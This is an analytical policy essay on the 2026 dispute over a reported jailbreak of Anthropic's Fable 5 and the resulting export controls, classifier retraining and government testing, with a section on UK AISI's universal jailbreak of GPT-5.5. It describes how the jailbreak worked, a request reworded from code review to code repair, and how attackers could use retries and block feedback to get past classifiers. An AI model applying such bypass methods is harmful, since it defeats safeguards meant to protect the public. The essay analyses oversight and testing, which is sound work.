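Officials had been worried about Mythos for some time. Herrera and Nolan summarise a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before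 Fable 5 was public. More red-teaming of Fable 5 wouldn't address the concern about access, because Anthropic would have to show who has access to Mythos and how it checks them.

The order also made it harder to produce evidence about Fable 5. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from working with the model and, as thezvi points out, shut out UK AISI, which was still improving its attack when Fable 5 launched.

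### What the researchers got from the model

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to whom Anthropic sent a copy. She believes she is the only outside expert who has read it. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked for repairs instead, Fable 5 complied. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several manual steps.

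Anthropic's later account adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how someone could exploit a vulnerability. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon's concerns centred on this ability to write "proofs of concept", according to people familiar with them. The descriptions are probably closer than they sound, because a natural way to test a repair is to trigger the flaw before and after it, and a script that does this can serve as a proof of concept. An attacker can use the same script a defender needs to confirm the repair as a starting point for a real exploit.

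The repair can also help an attacker, because it reveals where the flaw was. Kahn (2026) makes this point in *‘Fix this code’* against the most reassuring reading of the report, since the model had to find a vulnerability before it could repair it. But the attacker would still need a copy of the target's code and would have to build the rest of the attack. Kahn notes that Mythos is unusual because it can find several vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own, and the technique that Moussouris describes didn't give access to that ability.

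Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. She calls finding, fixing and testing flaws the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security, and argues that Anthropic can't block it without making the model worse at that work. She has a strong case that the output was useful to defenders. But Fable 5 blocked the first request and answered a reworded one that led to much the same information, which makes the finding a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic also treated it as a jailbreak. It called the finding narrow on 12 June and later classed it as minor, meaning it reached only into the safety margin.

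Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, which would normally weaken her testimony. But Willison (2026) quotes her telling The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticising. Her description also agrees with Anthropic's on the main points. The administration reportedly responded by calling her a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address what she said about the report. Publishing the report, with any dangerous details removed, would have let other experts check her reading.

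### The charge that Anthropic refused to fix it

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave its side in a post on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks rejected the argument that the jailbreak wasn't serious, arguing that any way to operate a cyberweapon is serious.

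Other officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That would be a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition. Very little public evidence supports this claim. Axios' sources said that Amazon had reached only "portions" of Mythos, and Moussouris describes nothing close to full access. The other five companies called officials, but none of the accounts describes what they had found.

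Anthropic responded to most of this in a statement on the evening of the order. It said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find without any bypass. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and that it believed the order was based on a report it had reviewed.

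Sources disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first position was that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to the company said it never refused to resolve the problem. Both may be roughly right. Anthropic clearly declined to take Fable 5 down on Friday afternoon, arguing that the finding didn't justify doing so, but that is different from refusing to repair it. A developer can switch off a model in 90 minutes but can't train and test a new classifier in that time, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model by the deadline was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

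Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. More than 80 people had signed by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday, Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 signatories, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency. Axios put the number at nearly 150.

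The signatories argued that the order took the best tools from defenders while Chinese models kept improving. They also wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They said GPT-5.5, recent Opus and Sonnet models, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do reviews like the one in Amazon's report.

The letter is good evidence of what these professionals already do with other models, but much weaker evidence about the jailbreak because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed. The claim that Mythos isn't uniquely good also goes too far. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced working exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8, and the company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The signatories were probably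 right about the tasks in Amazon's report, but the officials were worried about harder tasks.

### The comparison with weaker models

On 30 June, Anthropic published its main evidence on how severe the finding was. It had given other models the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report and checked whether they could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 and whether they could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit.

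| Model | Identified the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic says that "many" less capable models found the vulnerabilities and names three as examples, so some of the other five may have found them too. It says that every model it tested succeeded at the exploit demonstration. Haiku 4.5 is the most striking entry, because it belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Kimi K2.7 matters most for the government's stated concern, because it comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Chinese intelligence service would not need to jailbreak an American model to get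 this particular help.

The announcement doesn't report how many attempts each model needed or how much help the testers gave it. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts with expert guidance is a much poorer substitute than one that succeeds immediately. Still, the results agree with what Moussouris and the letter's signatories say about other models, and thezvi reports that nobody had claimed Moussouris was mistaken.

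Anthropic infers from these results that the jailbreak added little risk. If an attacker can get the same output from a free or unrestricted model, the jailbreak gives no uplift, and withdrawing Fable 5 takes nothing away from the attacker. This reasoning is sound for the flaws in Amazon's report, but it is harder to know what else the same technique could have produced.

A test made up of easy tasks can't show how much a jailbreak could unlock. If a schoolchild and a mathematician both solve ten simple sums, we can't conclude that they are equally good at mathematics. Similarly, Haiku 4.5 would match Fable 5 on an easy flaw whether or not the jailbreak had given access to everything Mythos can do. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations in proportion to how much more likely it is under one than under the other. Here the result is about equally likely under both,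 so the comparison by itself should barely change a regulator's view of how much the jailbreak could unlock.

Thezvi illustrates the objection with a bear that leaves its cage and eats two flowers. The escape matters because the bear may do more than eat flowers next time. He doesn't think the objection applies here, because in his view nothing escaped, but he proposes an experiment to settle the question. Testers would take valuable real-world code, still unpatched, in which Mythos had found and exploited a vulnerability that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't. People who didn't know where the vulnerability was would try to exploit the code using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others would try using the two weaker models.

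Such an experiment could be small. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.8% of the time. If the hard tasks had similar success rates and the attempts were independent, a technique that gave full access to Mythos 5's ability would have a 0.116⁵ chance of failing five tasks in a row, or about 1 in 48,000. If the technique gave only the ability of Opus 4.8, the chance would be 0.912⁵, or 63%. Five failures would therefore be about 30,000 times as likely if the technique gave only Opus 4.8's ability, which would practically rule out that it had removed the safeguards completely.

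Five tasks couldn't rule out a technique that works only occasionally, because one that worked on one hard task in ten would still fail all five 59% of the time. Attackers also improve their methods, as UK AISI did with its own jailbreak before launch. Because the vulnerabilities would be real and unpatched, the testers would need a secure setting and a way to warn the code's maintainers.

Anthropic said that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws from Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had to assemble test scripts by hand from the model's repairs, which is probably better evidence for Anthropic's claim. If the technique had switched off the safeguards, the researchers could have asked the model for finished exploits, and they would have had good reason to include one in a report about the danger. Their manual work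 suggests that the classifiers were still blocking the more dangerous requests, though the researchers may not have tried making them.

An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach the level Mythos had set. On this view, it doesn't matter that Haiku 4.5 leaks the same answer, because the model behind its safeguards is less capable than Mythos. This is a reasonable basis for holding Fable 5 to a stricter standard than weaker models, but it doesn't show that Amazon's technique came close to breaching that standard.

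### The demand for unbreakable safeguards

During the talks, officials reportedly insisted that Anthropic give Fable 5 guardrails that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan, who mention these reports, add that many AI security experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way and know of no technical fix. Anthropic had said at launch that full robustness was probably impossible, and in its statement on the order it said it suspected the same was true for every developer. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* concludes that the demand mostly exposed gaps in the government's knowledge.

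No finite amount of testing could show that a model meets such a standard. The claim covers every possible prompt, so proving it by testing would require trying them all, while a single successful attack would disprove it. A model that reads text as a sequence of tokens, or word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 could receive 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different prompts of just 100 tokens, and real prompts can be thousands of times longer. More failed attacks lower the upper bound on the jailbreak rate, which is 3/*T* by the rule of three, but never to zero.

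Dual use makes the standard even harder to meet. A classifier that never helped an intruder with copied faulty code would also have to refuse to repair that code for its owner. According to Axios, Moussouris wrote on X that any fix for Amazon's technique would make the model less useful to defenders. After Fable 5 returned, she complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the fix had done so. The only sure way to satisfy the officials would have been to block nearly all work with code or keep the model switched off.

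The Decoder suggests asking how severe a jailbreak is and how quickly the developer counters it. Developers can measure both, and a government can set limits on them. For example, a government might accept minor jailbreaks if the developer fixes them within a few days, but treat any technique that unlocks a Mythos-level exploit as grounds for suspension.

Officials had a better argument when they complained about Anthropic's conduct. The source close to the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access "rather than dismissing [it] as isolated". Since nobody can prove that safeguards are unbreakable, the public depends on someone finding the next weakness before an attacker does. The developer is best placed to find it because it has the model's internals, the classifiers, the stored traffic and the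 engineers who can make a repair. The agencies have much less, and Axios reports doubts about how much cybersecurity talent remains in the administration after several departures from the White House and the sidelining of the country's top cyber agency.

A government in that position can reasonably expect the developer to keep searching for jailbreaks after launch and to report what it finds unprompted. In June, the government learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, which had told Anthropic first. If Anthropic had reported the finding to officials itself, along with the comparison test and some results on harder tasks, they would at least have had something to examine before Friday's deadline. Anthropic had little time to do this, because the order came only three days after launch.

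Even thezvi, who considers the government's grounds nonsense, thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked and argued afterwards. He writes that a future request may be better founded, and he wants developers to be in the habit of complying. A short pause would also have given both sides time to run the tests that neither had published. But a voluntary pause is risky for a developer because it has no fixed end, especially if the government hasn't said what evidence would satisfy it.

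A duty to report also works only if developers don't routinely lose their products for reporting honestly. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company that expects a recall after every minor finding has a reason to search less thoroughly or to play down what it finds.

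Four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick about these gaps on 18 June. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks which technical evaluations and red-team reports the order was based on and whether the department had tested other models for the same capability. It also asks what specific criteria the department would use to decide whether to restore public access and who in the administration would make that decision.

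## How Fable 5 was restored

Fable 5 came back after 18 days of negotiation, during which Anthropic retrained a classifier, let government researchers test it and made several promises about its future conduct. Most of what the public knows about these steps comes from Anthropic or unnamed officials.

### The technical talks

WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that, after meetings on Monday 15 June, a person briefed on them said the Commerce Department was willing to let consumers use Fable 5 again, but probably only once Anthropic had fully resolved the jailbreak. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports much the same condition. Neither article explains how officials would decide that Anthropic had met it.

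Anthropic sent people who could argue about technical details. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, the head of external affairs, led the talks for the company. Logan Graham, the head of its frontier red team, and Nicholas Carlini, a senior security researcher, flew in to join them. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban* adds that the company presented how its cyber safeguards worked. Anthropic still maintained that the government had overstated the danger.

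WIRED reports that White House officials asked the NSA to help review the reported weaknesses before imposing the controls, and that the NSA thought Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. It isn't clear whether the NSA meant a few of the guardrails or all of them. The difference matters because UK AISI had already got past some of them before launch.

The fullest account of what happened next comes from a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The official said Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning further changes, but CAISI and the NSA told the company that the changes weren't good enough. Anthropic made more, and the heads of the various agencies gradually approved them. If the official is right, Anthropic's first repair failed some kind of test. The official didn't say what testers had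 got the model to produce or how the later version did better.

### Mythos 5 returns first

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Earlier in the month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz.

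Foreign partners had to wait for access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it lacks Fable 5's cyber classifiers, because Lutnick based the decision on who would use the model. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to have access. Without the classifiers, those safeguards must mainly have been the choice of partners and the checks on them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", its stated ground for the June order. Limiting access to a list of approved American organisations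 directly addresses those risks and the earlier complaint about a South Korean partner.

The return of Mythos 5 therefore provided almost no evidence about Fable 5's safeguards. Staged access can produce such evidence when early users get the same system the public will later use, because the developer can count jailbreaks and false positives among a few thousand people before releasing it to millions. Mythos 5's users never encountered the classifiers in question, and Fable 5 returned to everyone at once only five days later. The government could have asked Anthropic to give the repaired Fable 5 to verified businesses for a few weeks first. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group in roughly this way on the same day as the letter.

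### The new classifier and the 99% figure

Anthropic's main technical evidence was an improved classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. The company hasn't published how many attempts that figure is based on, what code they were made on, or who made them. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 attempts, all of them blocked, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% get through. If one attempt got through, they would need about 475.

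Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* mistakenly gives the figure as 99.9%. That would mean a tenth as many failures as the correct figure, which makes a large difference to someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of attempts blocked | At least one success in 100 tries | In 300 tries | In 1,000 tries |
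|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.5% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

If the safeguards blocked exactly 99% of attempts, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within a few hundred tries, which a simple script could send in an afternoon. But the real chance of success could be much lower, or somewhat higher, for several reasons.

The most important question is what counts as a successful jailbreak. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. If that is right, even an attacker who retried many times would get only useless fragments. But Anthropic has not published examples of these responses or a method for grading them, although the automated grader from its January study would have suited the task.

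The attempts are also unlikely to be independent. A classifier usually gives the same result when it receives the same text, so whether an attempt succeeds may depend mostly on the code the attacker submits. Suppose 100 attackers each try to break into a different program. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, about 63 attackers succeed within 100 tries each. If the outcome depends only on the program, one attacker succeeds on the first try and the other 99 never do. Anthropic's figure is compatible with both cases, and a regulator could tell them apart by asking for the results of repeated attempts on each program.

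Attackers can also improve their chances by learning which wordings fail. Anthropic notifies users when the classifier blocks a request, which is fair to honest customers but also gives attackers that information. Boundary Point Jailbreaking exploits this kind of feedback.

Account bans make repeated attempts harder. Suppose Anthropic closes an account after 20 blocked attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, each account gives the attacker about an 18% chance, and 300 attempts require 15 accounts. How much this helps depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and how confidently Anthropic can treat a blocked request as a sign of bad intent. The new classifier blocks more ordinary debugging, so innocent programmers will also have requests blocked, and Anthropic can't ban people for a handful of blocks.

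The new classifier makes little difference for Amazon's own examples, because Opus 4.8, which answers in Anthropic's apps when the classifier blocks a request, had matched Fable 5 on all of them. A user who repeats Amazon's experiment may get the same help from Opus 4.8. The classifier improves public safety only if the technique could also have made Fable 5 produce something more dangerous, and Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no such ability.

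### One technique and its variants

A high block rate on a known technique shows that Anthropic fixed the weakness Amazon had found, but not how well the classifier handles similar techniques. People have many ordinary reasons to ask a model to work through faulty code, and an attacker can choose whichever one the classifier handles worst. Trajectory Labs had already adapted its Firefox attack to one update of the safeguards.

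To measure resistance to variants, people who hadn't worked on the classifier would write several hundred new versions of the technique and hide them from Anthropic's engineers until training had ended. If the classifier then blocked 99% of attempts with the original technique but only 80% with the variants, an attacker would need 100 tries on average to succeed with the original and five with the variants. Anthropic has published no result of this kind.

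Some indirect evidence suggests that the classifier covers more than Amazon's wording. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour in the report, and the company's usual training method includes altered versions of harmful exchanges. The rise in false positives is further evidence, because a classifier that had only memorised one technique would rarely interfere with ordinary debugging, and Anthropic expected this one to do so regularly. But regulators can't tell from this evidence whether the classifier blocks 95% or 60% of variants. They can't tell from FAR.AI's July tests either, because those used general-purpose techniques.

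### CAISI's unpublished judgement

Anthropic's announcement has only one sentence about the government's tests. In it, Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI has published no statement confirming or explaining this.

Later accounts can make the judgement look better supported than it is. The law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that CAISI "independently tested" the safeguards, and Johnson writes that CAISI had stress-tested them. Both summarise Anthropic's announcement, so all three accounts depend on the company whose product CAISI was testing.

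Anthropic probably didn't invent the CAISI researchers' judgement that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had just restored access and could withdraw it again, so misquoting its researchers would have been reckless. But the phrase is ambiguous. The safeguards could be the strongest CAISI had seen, and a skilled team might still jailbreak the model within a week.

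Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the controls, concluded that the whole episode had been unnecessary. In a thread quoted in *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, he pointed out that CAISI had been positive about the old safeguards as well as the new ones. That is hard to reconcile with an official's statement to Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes. Both accounts could be true if the researchers admired the safeguards as a whole but still thought Amazon's technique got through too often. The accounts could also reflect different testers or different dates. The test results would settle the question, but nobody has released them.

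The missing information is basic. Neither CAISI nor Anthropic has published:

- which tasks the testers attempted, and whether any needed Mythos-level ability
- how many people worked on the tests, and for how many hours
- whether they adapted their attacks to the new classifier
- how often they succeeded against the old and new safeguards
- what result the safeguards had to achieve before the government would approve them.

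Secrecy about methods can't explain the gap, because the system card had given UK AISI's rough hours and results without revealing its attack.

A more likely explanation is that CAISI wasn't allowed to publish. In a U.S. Senate letter dated 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd cited a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the administration had told CAISI to stop releasing the findings of its model tests. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. As recently as 1 May, CAISI had released an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes an agency in a weak position. In April the White House had removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic.

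CAISI's place in government also complicates its role as an outside check, because it belongs to the department that imposed the controls, negotiated their removal and announced the success. That doesn't mean its researchers slanted their findings, but publishing them would let others check. CAISI's influence may grow, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a Financial Times report that CAISI and the NSA would play a central part in setting and monitoring future standards.

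The lack of a published pass mark is probably the most serious gap. Setting one before testing would let the developer know what to aim for and the public see whether it succeeded. Without one, officials can keep asking for further repairs, or accept whatever result they have when they want the dispute to end. Five senators raised this issue in August in another U.S. Senate letter (2026), asking how the administration would distinguish isolated jailbreaks from weaknesses a developer can repair and from capabilities that create unacceptable risk. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing, and how a company could present evidence or appeal.

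### The letter of 30 June and Anthropic's promises

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, and the large cloud platforms were to follow.

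Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* says it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about access by foreign nationals. The worldwide release suggests that Anthropic hadn't started to exclude them, so the department must have decided that it could accept foreign users. That decision depended on how well the safeguards worked and what a user could gain by breaking them.

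*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lists three commitments Anthropic had made. Anthropic's announcement of the same day describes roughly the same commitments more specifically.

| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | Related promises in Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|
| Look for security risks and address them | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and share the resulting safeguards so that the government can test them |
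| Work with the government on protocols and standards for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give designated agencies early access to models and safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them; provide teams and computing power for joint research; help write a voluntary standard for the industry |
| Report malicious activity | Notify the government of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, share threat reports before publication and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |

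Early access applies to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so Anthropic doesn't have to submit every release. It had released Sonnet 5, a smaller model, apparently by its own decision, and thezvi reports no objections on safety grounds.

These are promises about conduct, and none of them makes Fable 5 harder to jailbreak today. Anthropic's promise to report a break afterwards is not evidence of how many hours an expert would need to break the new classifier. Under the new arrangement, though, officials should hear about the next jailbreak from the company itself and receive the repair to test. Early access could also produce the evidence that was missing this time, if the testers have long enough and someone publishes the results.

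The wording gives Anthropic considerable discretion. The company promises to act "quickly" on "significant" jailbreaks, but it sets no deadline and doesn't define a significant jailbreak, though it was drafting a severity scale that could help. It also promises to share safeguards it builds in response to a jailbreak, but this doesn't clearly cover a later decision to loosen a safeguard. Spencer Fane notes that the commitments' specific terms remain undisclosed.

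The letter also lets the government enforce Anthropic's commitments. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The second condition gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep its word, but the first is broad enough to cover a new jailbreak, a new rival model or a change of mind in the White House. Spencer Fane finds no criteria for reimposing controls and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

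The government kept some influence over Mythos 5 in practice, even without the licence requirement. On the day Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad.

### The cost to ordinary users

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This was hard to avoid because Amazon's technique was to ask for code repairs.

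Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, and without one the 99% means little, because a classifier that blocked every request involving code would stop Amazon's technique 100% of the time. A regulator needs both numbers, measured on the same version of the system, to know whether Anthropic made the classifier better at telling the two kinds of request apart or only widened the safety margin.

Complaints came quickly. *Fable 6* quotes a user whose request to mark up changes in a real-estate software contract triggered the safeguards, although thezvi adds that the previous version was already bad in this respect. Stamos expected the harm to fall mainly on companies that sell security services. He argued that they might get trusted access for their own staff but couldn't build a product on a model their customers weren't allowed to use, so they would turn to Chinese models. Thezvi thinks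 Stamos exaggerates, because most such products don't need Fable, and Opus remains well ahead of the Chinese alternatives. Thezvi also expected the safeguards to become less obstructive with time.

By August, Anthropic had reduced false positives in one field, biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut the number of biology requests falling back to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The update doesn't concern the cyber classifier, but it shows how far a developer can reduce false positives within two months. A regulator would also want to know whether the safeguards still blocked harmful requests at the same rate.

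### Politics or proof

Some observers doubt that technical evidence decided much. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the original order as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Johnson reports that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". According to thezvi, Anthropic calmed the government down by making its safeguards stupider.

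The officials' own comments partly support this view, because they concern obedience and trust more than the strength of a classifier. One official told Fox Business that Anthropic's reaction to the problem had led to the controls, and that the administration felt deeper engagement could have avoided them. According to The Decoder, officials also resented that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the government to set up the voluntary review process in the June executive order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in the order, S&P Global reports.

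The end of the dispute fits the same pattern. Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role to reduce friction, and Lutnick addressed his letters to Brown. However, a source told Axios that Amodei never stepped aside. The US official quoted by Axios said Anthropic had eventually understood that it needed to be on the government's side. The company also had money at stake. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its products.

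The evidence that testing mattered is weaker but not negligible. CAISI and the NSA reportedly rejected Anthropic's first repair and asked for a better one, which would have been unnecessary if officials only wanted a show of cooperation. That report comes from a single unnamed official, who had an interest in making the process look rigorous. Anthropic also accepted a classifier that annoyed its paying customers, even while arguing that the jailbreak was harmless.

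The gap between the two letters suggests that Anthropic's promises weren't enough to restore Fable 5. By 26 June Anthropic had already promised to work with the government on standards and releases, and Lutnick had praised its "significant progress". He released Mythos 5 that day but kept Fable 5 offline for several more days. Wingrove and Metz read this as a sign that the government was still wary of making the technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's safeguards. The delay could also have been procedural, for example if an agency head hadn't yet signed.

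Fable 5 probably could not have returned without the repair, but there is no good evidence that the repair would have been enough without the promises. If officials had a technical threshold in mind, the next developer in the same position can't find out whether Anthropic met it comfortably or barely.

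## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: staged release with known jailbreaks

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI released two models to the public after UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for both. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with a fix that no outsider had managed to check. It released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, and to the public 13 days later.

### A six-hour jailbreak and an unchecked repair

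Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI access to the model and a set of malicious cyber requests that the safeguards should have blocked. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to produce forbidden content for every request in the set, including in multi-turn agentic work.

The model behind these safeguards was very capable at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. UK AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

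OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration error kept UK AISI from verifying the final version. OpenAI says the error was in the version it gave the institute, while The Decoder says it was in the deployed version. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* doesn't specify which version was affected. The difference matters because an error in the deployed version may have left customers using GPT-5.5 with safeguards that didn't work as designed, whereas if only the test copy was faulty, the updated safeguards may have worked well but lacked an outside check. OpenAI's account is probably right because the company is in the best position to know, though it also has an interest in giving the less embarrassing explanation.

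Outside red-teamers also attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak they found. OpenAI does not claim that this configuration blocked UK AISI's jailbreak.

A regulator therefore needs evidence about the system that customers use, including the model, the classifiers, their thresholds, the written policy they apply and the rules that determine which traffic they check. Safeguards can differ between products built on the same model. OpenAI updated its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 24 April to add information about the safeguards for its API, so a test of the ChatGPT app alone wouldn't have covered them.

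Two inexpensive steps would help. A developer can record the exact configuration that testers attacked and list every change it makes before launch. Testers can then repeat their known jailbreaks from ordinary customer accounts on launch day. For GPT-5.5, repeating the jailbreaks would probably have shown within hours whether OpenAI's repair worked on the public version.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

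The US government had no settled procedure for using such evidence. President Trump's executive order of 2 June was meant to provide a voluntary one for new models. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), he had postponed signing it for two weeks over concerns that it might stifle innovation.

According to the order's text in the Federal Register, besides giving the government early access to a "covered frontier model", a developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as one and work with officials to choose the first trusted partners. The order doesn't say what a developer must show before extending access from partners to the public.

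The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those found, and prioritize and distribute patches. Faster patching would reduce what an attacker can do with any jailbroken model, but the order provides no similar channel for reporting jailbreaks.

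Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and The Next Web reports that the White House said on 3 August it had met the deadline. The framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified, though the framework itself isn't. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies discussed a draft with officials on 4 August. Fortune (2026) says the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that no participant had publicly described a final agreement and that the administration hadn't said when testing would begin.

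There is a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy. Campus Technology notes that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could help malicious developers evaluate and improve their own systems. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether officials apply the rules consistently, and the argument doesn't apply to a pass mark for safeguards. For example, publishing a rule that experts must fail to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours of work wouldn't help an attacker find one.

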